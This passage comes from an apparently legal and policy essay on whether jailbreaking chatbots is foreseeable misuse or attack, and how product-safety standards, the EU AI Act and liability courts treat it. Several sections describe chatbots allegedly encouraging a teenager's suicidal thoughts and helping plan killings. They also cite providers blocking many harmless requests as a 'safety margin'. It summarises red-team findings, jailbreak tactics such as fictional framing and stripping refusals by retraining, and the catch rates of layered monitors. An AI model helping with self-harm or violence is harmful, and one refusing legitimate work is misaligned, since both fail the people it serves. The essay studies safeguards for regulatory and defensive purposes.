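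For image generators, much depends on what counts as a significant modification, which the Act doesn't define. Suppose somebody publishes a small add-on file that turns an open-weight image model into a nudification tool within minutes. Anyone who offers the combined system for that purpose falls under the first case of the ban. The original developer could argue that the add-on significantly modified the model, while a regulator could reply that any user can install a file.

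## On which side of the line does jailbreaking fall?

Most jailbreaking counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse under Guide 51, because a provider can readily predict that some users will try it. Rules that depend on good faith, or on whether the person is an outsider, can classify it differently, and may even treat two people differently for typing the same words.

Jailbreaking is hard to classify because it resembles both misuse and attack. The person usually has an account, often a paid one, and uses the same interface as everyone else. In this they are like a machine operator, who is entitled to use the machine. But they are deliberately trying to defeat a safeguard. Some do it out of curiosity or irritation, and some because they want help with a crime.

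People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, somebody claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic released it, and Anthropic disputed the claim, as SecurityWeek reported. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Anthropic believed the jailbreaks reported by then had reached only this margin. It had an obvious interest in playing down the episode, but it also found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A person can evidently defeat a safeguard without getting anything dangerous,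 just as a worker can reach past a machine guard set well back from the blade without touching the blade.

### How predictable is jailbreaking?

People were sharing jailbreak prompts online soon after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers who traced the prompts found 803 accounts that had created or shared them, including 28 that did so for more than 100 days. In another early study, people let researchers collect their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Most of the potentially unsafe use in those chats came from attempts to jailbreak the model with prompts from online platforms, and more than 70 per cent of these attempts worked. Free access may have attracted unusually adventurous users, and models have improved since, so neither finding gives a rate for today's paying customers.

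Jailbreaking doesn't seem to require unusual writing either. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) covers more than 2 million real conversations, some from general chatbots and some from communities devoted to jailbreaking. Jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary variety and how well the text compressed, and the complexity of users' attempts remained stable over time. A simple prompt may still have taken someone a long time to find, but others can copy it once it has been found.

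The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long it takes to find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work for a wide range of malicious requests to one model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's experts, posing as attackers, had found a universal jailbreak for every system tested.

The effort needed to jailbreak a system varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. However, biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on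 some recent systems, and models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Later models were still vulnerable. In its July 2026 account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could see the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. A real attacker can't see either and would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

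By September, four private testing firms had found no jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added measures against them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". Fable 5 had also held up well in a public bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked for a specific task.

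Customers need much less skill to jailbreak other models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a technique that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for a technique that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject tested, and at $24 for cybersecurity alone. FAR.AI found no such technique for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The UK institute did succeed against GPT-5.6, but it used human experts with privileged access. Some of the components that worked on the weaker models were public, and a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

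### A million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, that one in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, and that one attempt in 20 succeeds:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 attempts a day

100 ÷ 20 = 5 successes a day

This comes to about 1,800 successes a year, although the chance of one in any particular conversation is only 1 in 200,000. If the successes are independent, a day without any will come about once every five months. The provider can be almost certain that some customer will succeed tomorrow, without knowing which one. Guide 51 refers to the experience of the whole population of users, which calls for this kind of prediction.

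A much better safeguard doesn't change that. If only one attempt in 200 succeeds, there will still be a success every two days on average. If somebody publishes a prompt that works half the time, and everyone making an attempt uses it, the number rises to 50 a day. Repeated attempts also raise a user's chance of success. A user who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 20 chance, has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts won't be fully independent, since a safeguard that blocks one version of a request will often block the next.

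These figures count successful jailbreaks, not injuries, so the provider would have to estimate the harm separately. Most of the five might produce nothing worse than a rude joke. The provider can also predict jailbreaking without knowing the wording of next month's prompt, just as a machine designer can predict that operators will bypass a switch without knowing whether they will use tape or wire.

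### Five people who get past a refusal

Jailbreakers differ too much for a single classification, so it helps to compare particular people:

- A distressed teenager asks about ways to hurt themselves. The model refuses, and the teenager asks again as part of a story.
- A curious user copies a prompt from a public forum to see whether it works.
- A criminal wants help with a fraud and tries public prompts until one succeeds.
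- A skilled team with criminal aims spends weeks developing a new universal jailbreak.
- Somebody downloads an open-weight model and retrains it so that it no longer refuses.

Retraining defeats the same safeguard as jailbreaking, though strictly speaking jailbreaking works through what a person types. The table applies the five tests from the discussion of deliberate wrongdoing. "In" means the designer would have to consider the act as misuse.

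| Test | Teenager | Curious user | Criminal | Skilled team | Retrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | In | In | In | In | In |
| Intention | Disputed | Out | Out | Out | Out, if the supplier rules it out |
| Good faith | In | Probably in | Out | Out | Depends on purpose |
| Who acts | In | In | In | In, if they use their own accounts | In |
| Control | In | In | In | Partly in | Only before release |

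The intention test is hard to apply to the teenager, who knows that the model refused but may not understand the danger. Guide 51's notes on vulnerable users are meant for people like this. The curious user and the criminal know what they are doing, so a test that excludes deliberate acts would exclude their jailbreaks and nearly all others.

The good-faith test separates the curious user from the criminal. The curious user at most breaks the provider's rules, which few people would consider unlawful, while the criminal is plainly acting in bad faith. Someone who retrains a model may be a researcher studying dangerous answers or a fraudster who wants them, and the retraining may look the same in both cases.

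Control varies more across these cases than the other tests do. A provider can do a good deal in the teenager's case. OpenAI trains Astra to apply stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, and its tests for this include adversarial requests about self-harm. For the curious user and the criminal, much depends on how hard the provider has tried. The UK AI Security Institute found that general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attack, and it attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money companies put into them. Every weakness that FAR.AI found in its tests likewise belonged to a known class with an existing defence. Better safeguards will delay the skilled team, but the provider can't assume they will stop it.

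A developer has almost no control over an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The UK institute reports that basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply. It has seen early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data works, but says it is unclear how effective or precise the method can be.

### What the main texts would decide

The next table applies the texts themselves to jailbreaking. The machinery and medical-device documents don't cover chatbots, so those two rows are analogies. The EU duties that rely on Articles 3(13) and 15(5) will apply only to high-risk systems, so the AI Act rows assume that each person is using a high-risk system.

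| Text | Teenager | Curious user | Criminal | Skilled team | Retrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse, unless the result is a new product |
| CEN and CENELEC guidance (2021) | Misuse | Probably misuse | Abuse | Abuse | Depends on purpose |
| ISO/TR 22100-4 | Misuse | Probably misuse | Criminal act | Criminal act | Depends on purpose |
| IEC 62366-1 | Probably not abnormal use | Disputed | Disputed | Abnormal use | Abnormal use |
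| AI Act, Article 3(13) | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse, unless the result is a new system |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not covered |

Guide 51 and Article 3(13) lead to nearly the same answers because their definitions are similar. The skilled team is the least certain case, because a provider might argue that weeks of specialist work are not "readily" predictable. But the UK institute's results make it hard for a provider to claim surprise when capable people succeed.

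Guide 51 refers to the "use of a product", and retraining is one of the main uses of open weights. Retraining a model to remove its refusals might be misuse of the original model, or it might create a new one for which the retrainer is responsible. The result seems more like a modified copy if the retrainer keeps it for private use, but a retrainer who sells it under their own name looks more like a supplier.

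The CEN and CENELEC guidance and ISO's 2018 machinery report both exclude criminals' actions from misuse. A provider following either one could therefore prepare for jailbreaking by curious users but not by criminals, even though both paste the same prompt into the same model.

IEC exempts a deliberate violation as "abnormal use" only when the interface can't reasonably prevent it. In a chatbot, the conversation is the interface, so refusals, follow-up questions and offers of support are all interface measures. A model that recognised the teenager's distress from earlier messages could respond to it even when the request came as a story. If that improvement is reasonable, the teenager's act isn't abnormal use. For the curious user and the criminal, the answer depends on what reasonable improvements the provider could still make. If a well-known public prompt still works on the model, the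 provider can probably make some.

### Is a paying user an "unauthorised third party"?

Suppose a bank buys a system that assesses loan applications. Applicants type in their circumstances, and a bank clerk can question the system about its assessment. Article 15(5) probably covers an applicant who types a prompt that manipulates the system into approving a loan, just as it probably covers the job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. But the clerk works for the provider's customer, so "third party" is a strained description of a clerk who types the same prompt to get a friend's loan approved. The ordinary meaning of the term fits a person who subscribed directly to the provider even less well, because that person is the other party to the contract.

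Engineers may well ignore this distinction. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* places deceptive input under Article 15(5) and focuses on the input data, regardless of who supplied it. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) describes the same paragraph as explicitly requiring protection from adversarial attacks. Ignoring the distinction is sensible engineering, because a measure that stops the applicant's trick will usually stop the clerk's as well. It is weaker as a reading of the law, since the legislators could have written "any person" but did not.

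The robustness rule in Article 15(4) may also cover the clerk's case, because it refers in particular to errors arising from a system's "interaction with natural persons or other systems". *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which discusses the draft Act, finds that the Article as a whole covers what engineers traditionally mean by resilience. A system that drops its lending rules because of a strangely worded message has arguably made an error through interaction with a person. But the clerk caused the error on purpose, and "errors, faults or inconsistencies" sounds like a list of accidents.

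The duty to assess foreseeable misuse is a safer basis. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that this duty partly makes up for the limits of Article 15. It also doesn't depend on whether the clerk is a third party, since the provider has to ask only whether a clerk might foreseeably do this. But unlike Article 15(5), Article 9 doesn't list technical measures against attack, so a provider that relied on Article 9 alone would have less guidance on what to build.

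### Do terms of service make the use unauthorised?

Providers' terms commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards. One could argue that customers have permission to use the model only on those terms, so jailbreaking exceeds that permission. The IEC's definition of an inside attack supports this argument because it covers authorised people who use a system in unapproved ways. OpenAI's policies prohibit malicious activity, and the company may restrict or ban an account it considers dangerous.

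In product safety, breaking the supplier's rules is not enough to turn misuse into attack. If it were, a supplier could reduce its duties by writing longer rules. A furniture company, for example, could forbid children to climb its drawers and then dismiss any climbing as unauthorised use. Under Guide 51, a use that the supplier has ruled out can still count as misuse, and nothing about a chatbot's terms calls for a different approach.

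Computer-crime law doesn't give a simple answer either. Many provisions of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depend on whether someone accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that many attacks on AI may not require either. The Act also prohibits causing damage without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes any impairment to the integrity of a program or information. Even this broad definition is hard to apply to a jailbreak that changes the answer in one conversation and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. Court decisions on jailbreaking belong under liability law.

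Permission is also a poor guide to what a safeguard must withstand. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, so a participant who follows the scheme's rules has the company's approval. A thief who later types the same prompt is in a quite different legal position, but the prompt tests the safeguard in exactly the same way.

### Is a refusal a guard or a security boundary?

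A trained refusal seems closer to a machine guard than to a security boundary. A machine guard protects people from a hazard during ordinary work, and its designer expects some of them to interfere with it by simple means. A security boundary is where a system enforces a rule about who may do what, and its designer expects a capable opponent.

Operators bypass machine guards that slow them down or block their view, and users similarly have a reason to get round a model that refuses legitimate requests. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that detects dangerous requests, which now blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5.1 produces fewer of these false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic still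 chose a wide safety margin. A programmer whose ordinary debugging question is blocked will reword it, and the second message may look much like a jailbreak attempt. The machinery standard recommends removing the motive for bypassing a guard before making the guard harder to bypass, and this advice applies to models almost unchanged.

The comparison with machine guards fails in some important respects. A sound guard covers the opening every time, while a refusal is a learned tendency that holds for some wordings but not others. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 per cent. A machinery inspector would reject a fixed guard that was missing for one cycle in twelve, which is about how often Astra fails to refuse. An operator who tapes down a switch defeats one guard on one machine, whereas a working prompt may defeat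 the refusal in every conversation with that model until the provider responds.

A refusal doesn't check identity or permission either, so providers add other layers. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it may be about to produce harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while another model checks it. Accounts that repeatedly cause concern may be reviewed. Together these layers come closer to a security boundary, but they are also fallible. On deliberately difficult test cases, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology content and 80.6 per cent of high-risk cybersecurity content.

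How much protection the layers add together depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 of every 100 jailbreak requests, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of the dangerous answers it checks. If the two fail independently, two requests in 100 get through. If the jailbreaks that get past the model also tend to get past the monitor, up to ten do. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. But a jailbreaker keeps the attempts that beat both layers and discards the rest, so layers that fail independently in random testing may not do so for long under attack.

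### Misuse, attack or a split?

Jailbreaking is arguably misuse because the person uses the product through its normal input, in a way the provider can predict. The user may be among the people at risk, and the provider often has the best means of preventing the harm. Treating jailbreaking as misuse also helps the assessment cover the teenager and the dishonest clerk, whom a team looking for intruders might miss.

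Its drawback is that safety engineers are used to working from lists, so a provider could test its model against every known jailbreak and consider the job finished. That would be a mistake because attackers, unlike toddlers faced with a redesigned chest of drawers, study the safeguards to find ways around them. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, the older cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced a working exploit, but a search for new ones still succeeded.

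Jailbreaking fits better under deliberate attack than under reasonably foreseeable misuse. NIST's glossary already classifies it as an attack, and the methods used to find and fix jailbreaks come from security, including adversarial testing, rewards for reports and rapid repair after release. Many people can also use a jailbreaking technique once it is published, as they can with an exploit for a software flaw.

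But the label causes problems under the existing rules. Several standards allow a designer to leave attacks for somebody else to handle, and Article 15(5) covers only attacks by third parties. Security teams also tend to rank weaknesses by what an attacker gains. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives its lowest rating to a technique that takes an attacker no further than existing tools would. That is reasonable for cybercrime, but it would give the wrong result for the teenager, because information available elsewhere may still do great harm when a chatbot supplies it to a person in distress.

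A third possibility is to split jailbreaking by effort. The interlock standard does something similar for machines by requiring designers to consider defeat by hand or with readily available objects. For a chatbot, foreseeable misuse would cover public prompts and whatever an ordinary person might think of in an evening, and anything that took specialist skill or sustained work would be attack. Anthropic's scale includes effort in two of its four scores. The other two cover how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works on. One of the effort scores, discoverability, is highest for a technique that is already public and zero for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential.

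If jailbreaks are classified by the effort they take, the boundary between misuse and attack will move. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours on Monday may take a teenager two minutes on Friday if somebody posts it. That is inconvenient, but it describes the risk correctly, and assessors following Guide 51 should already revisit their work when circumstances change. A split by effort also sensibly makes a provider answerable for more misuse if anyone can find prompts that defeat its model in fifteen minutes than if defeating it takes days. The more serious problem is that effort doesn't measure severity. A team that works for weeks to get help with a biological weapon may matter more than a thousand people who want rude jokes.

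Splitting by purpose is less promising, since the curious user and the criminal may send identical messages. Anthropic makes the same point about professional security testing, where legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under whose authority. A provider can partly solve this by checking who its customers are. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of OpenAI's test tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92 per cent. Purpose can therefore help to decide how much access a person gets, but not whether the designer must consider people who lie about their purpose.

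Jailbreaking is usually both foreseeable misuse and an attack. A designer has to consider an act if it is foreseeable misuse, and classifying it as an attack helps the designer judge how the person is likely to behave when the first attempt fails. A provider can therefore record all five people as foreseeable and use security methods for those who will adapt, with the strength of the protection depending on the possible harm as well as the effort. It might reasonably accept that a determined user will sometimes get a rude joke, but it could not dismiss the skilled team in the same way if the model could help them build a weapon.

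## How does liability law treat misuse and attack?

In both the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury that involved misuse, even deliberate misuse, if the misuse was foreseeable. A third party's crime doesn't always excuse the manufacturer either. Standards committees decide in advance what a designer should anticipate, but a court deciding who pays for an injury can disagree with them. No court appears to have decided yet whether bypassing a chatbot's safeguards deprives a user, or the user's family, of the right to compensation.

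### When does misuse excuse an American manufacturer?

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts draw on the Restatements, which are summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Under a comment on the section, a product is not defective if it is safe for normal handling, so a person who knocks a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off has no claim if the glass breaks. Fischer (1979) concluded that misuse normally matters in these cases because it shows there was no defect.

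That left open how much abnormal handling a manufacturer should expect. Under the Restatement (Third), from 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. According to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, the comments extend this to foreseeable "misuse, alteration, and modification", so a manufacturer has to account for those in its designs and warnings. The article also explains that misuse bears on whether the product was defective and isn't a separate ground for suing.

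A defendant can use misuse in three ways:

- **No defect.** The product was reasonably safe for every use the manufacturer should have foreseen.
- **No causation.** The product was defective, but the misuse was so extraordinary that the law treats it as the real cause.
- **Shared fault.** The user was partly to blame. If a jury values the loss at $1 million and assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the user, the manufacturer in most states pays $700,000.

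Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer that argues misuse or modification was the sole cause of the harm must prove that the misuse or modification was so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, so an ordinary shortcut would rarely qualify.

The injured person still has to show what the manufacturer should have done differently. A model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts quotes a scholar who frames the basic question as whether leaving out the particular feature the plaintiff proposes was, on balance, right or wrong. The plaintiff needs to identify only one safeguard that would have helped, which is a narrower task than the designer's choice among all possible safeguards.

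### What if the owner removes the guard?

New York law is much more favorable to manufacturers when someone has altered the product. The leading case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, which the state's highest court decided in 1980. Reed-Prentice sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate. The buyer wanted to mould beads onto strings, which was impossible with the gate intact, so it cut a hole in the gate. An employee's hand went through the hole, and the machine crushed it.

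Reed-Prentice had good reason to expect the modification. Its representatives had visited the factory shortly before the sale and seen two identical machines with holes in their gates, and the buyer's manager had asked for a gate that suited the work. The manufacturer still won, and a lower court repeated in *Magee v. E. W. Bliss Co* (1986) that a manufacturer is not responsible for a third party's changes that destroy a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

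This is almost the opposite of the machinery standards. A designer who follows ISO 14119 has to look for the operator's motive to defeat an interlock and remove it if possible, but Reed-Prentice knew the motive and left it in place. New York's judges were worried about a duty without limits, and held in *Robinson* that a manufacturer need not make its safety features impossible to circumvent. In a later case reported by New York Courts, someone had rewired a mixer-grinder to bypass its interlock, and the court applied the same rule because the interlock had worked when the machine was sold.

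The New York case *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc* restates one exception to the rule, for a product that the manufacturer deliberately made usable without its safety feature. Since a 1998 case about a meat grinder, a manufacturer that is not liable for its design may still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of removing a guard.

A third limit concerns guards that don't last. Abdus-Salaam's 2014 opinion for the highest court in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* dealt with a tractor-driven post-hole digger. The owner had removed its plastic shield after years of use damaged it beyond repair. The rotating driveline later caught Jessica Bowers and injured her severely. The court held that the removal wasn't enough to dismiss the design claim, because there was evidence that the shield couldn't withstand ordinary use.

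*Hoover* is the better analogy for many jailbreaks. In *Robinson*, the buyer cut a hole in a gate that was sound. A person who types an unusual prompt does not change the model, and a refusal that fails when the question is reworded looks more like a shield that was never strong enough. Someone who retrains an open-weight model to remove its refusals is much closer to the *Robinson* buyer.

### When does a crime break the chain of causation?

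If somebody commits a crime between the manufacturer's mistake and the injury, the manufacturer can argue that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning that the criminal alone caused the harm. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second), an intentional crime normally excuses a careless person who merely created the opportunity for it, unless that person should have realised that somebody might take it.

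Section 449 covers conduct that is careless because of the risk of crime. If a hotel clerk gives a stranger the key to a guest's room and the stranger robs the guest, the hotel can't avoid liability just by blaming the robber, because robbery is one of the main reasons not to give strangers keys.

Section 449 favours the victims when applied to AI. A provider trains its model to refuse help with an attack because somebody might otherwise carry one out. If the provider built that safeguard carelessly, the attack is the hazard that made the provider careless. But the victim would first have to establish that the provider owed them a duty of care and that the model's answer made a difference. The provider has a reasonable defence if the attacker would have found the same information in a library.

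Courts don't always hold a manufacturer liable for a crime it could have foreseen. Diane Elsroth died in New York State in February 1986 after taking a Tylenol capsule that contained cyanide. An earlier wave of Tylenol poisonings had made such a crime foreseeable, but in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) a federal judge dismissed the claims against the manufacturer, relying partly on *Robinson*. The poisoner had altered the product after it left the factory, and the packaging had more protective features than the federal rules required. The judge considered how much protection the manufacturer had provided and did not require the package to be tamper-proof.

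Several lawsuits now raise the same issue for chatbots. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a man plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anybody (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replies that the constitutional protection of free speech doesn't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Another complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman in North Carolina a personalised plan for killing her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). No court has tested any of these claims at trial.

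OpenAI's argument in the Florida case depends on what "foreseeable" refers to. No company could have predicted that this man would attack this university, but OpenAI could predict that some of its users would be planning violence. That is enough to count as foreseeable under Guide 51. A duty to warn somebody usually requires more specific knowledge.

A company can also learn about a particular user later. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it was informed, while the woman's lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The order was interim and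 didn't settle who was right.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted.

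The Raines sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their complaint, they also propose an alternative design. They allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, saying the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and had found information about suicide elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted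 selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the full transcripts under seal.

The company's filing, which Futurism quotes, also attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and describes his use as unauthorised and unforeseeable. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that he repeatedly bypassed the chatbot's safety mechanisms, for example by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character. He also broke the usage policies, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, a point that PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* highlights.

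The argument that the user broke the company's rules seems the weakest. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller can't use contract terms to bar an otherwise valid claim for personal injury. A ban on using a chatbot for self-harm is also an odd defence against a claim by a suicidal teenager's family, because the company presumably wrote the ban knowing that some users would be suicidal.

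Circumvention is a more serious argument, but California sets a demanding test for a complete defence. OpenAI would have to prove that a teenager's pretence about a fictional character was highly extraordinary, even though jailbreaking of that kind was already common. The argument could help more in reducing OpenAI's share of the fault, if a jury were willing to put much blame on a 16-year-old in distress. It might also support the claim that the design was reasonable, if OpenAI can show that no practical safeguard would have distinguished Adam from a novelist.

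The 100 referrals to help could support either side. They are evidence that a safeguard was working, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger many times and did not end the conversation, which is what the Raines complain about.

### What have the courts decided?

The Raines' case had not reached a verdict by late 2026. In February a California court grouped it with similar suits, twelve in all, in a coordinated proceeding (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). In August the judge in charge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Neither of these procedural steps bears on whether Adam's conduct excuses OpenAI.

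A federal ruling from April 2026 is also procedural. The case concerned a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of related state suits, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused, finding too little overlap (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

The most useful ruling so far came in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the maker of a companion chatbot. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the Florida court let her design-defect claim go ahead and rejected the argument that software falls outside product liability by definition. The court distinguished the chatbot's design, including its lack of safeguards, from the content of particular messages.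 At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

California's courts may instead decide that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. Strict liability would then not apply, and the families would have to prove negligence.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints also describe some of the company's guardrails as easy to circumvent. In *Raine*, by contrast, OpenAI faults the user for circumventing its guardrails. Both sides could be right about the facts, in which case a court would have to decide whether the weakness of the safeguard or the user's circumvention of it matters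 more.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 law on defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. Member states have until the same date to write the Directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person there can't normally rely on the Directive itself against a private company. They would have to use the existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

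Article 4 defines products to include software, no matter how the supplier delivers it. The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, and several of those listed are relevant to misuse and attack:

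- the product's reasonably foreseeable use
- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it
- its ability to go on learning after sale
- relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety
- the needs of the group of users for whom it is intended.

Under a recital, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. This is narrower than Guide 51's test of predictability, because some predictable behaviour is also unreasonable. The recital's test would probably cover misuse by a distressed teenager but not by a fraudster.

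The fraudster's victims are in a better position. Under Article 13, a court can't reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. The 1985 law contained a similar rule, but that rule had little to do with hackers. The manufacturer may be able to recover money from the third party if it can find them. A court can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

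Suppose a stranger exploits a flaw in a connected heater and causes a fire. The owner is badly burned and loses €1 million, and a court considers the stranger 80 per cent to blame. If the flaw made the heater defective, the manufacturer owes the owner the full €1 million. In California, a defendant is liable for the whole economic loss but only for its own share of harms such as pain. If the loss were $400,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, plus $600,000 for pain, a manufacturer 20 per cent to blame would owe $400,000 plus 20 per cent of $600,000, or $520,000.

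Article 13 applies only if the product is defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove a defect, because people are entitled to expect a reasonable level of security, which may be less than perfect. Article 10 helps an injured person prove a defect by requiring a court to presume one if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A claim could therefore be easier to prove against a provider that neglected its duties under the AI Act.

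A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary security updates within its control. A chatbot provider that runs the model on its own servers keeps that control for as long as the service lasts, so it can't easily use this defence for a jailbreak discovered a year after release. Article 15 also prevents companies from limiting this liability by contract, so the provider can't rely on its terms of service.

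Chatbot providers do have a promising argument that a harmful answer is just information, which is not a product according to the Directive's recitals. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't liable for a defective product when a reader hurt herself by following its mistaken advice about a horseradish treatment. Claimants would probably reply, as in *Garcia*, that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, and the Directive's text doesn't settle the point.

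The table compares how the three legal systems would probably treat similar facts.

| Facts | New York | California | EU under the new Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer bypasses a guard and a worker is hurt | A design claim normally fails if the guard was sound | The bypass is a complete defence only if it was highly extraordinary | The employer's act doesn't reduce liability if the guard was defective |
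| A user gets round a chatbot's refusals and is hurt | Undecided | Undecided; the user's fault might reduce the damages | Undecided; the user's fault might reduce the damages |
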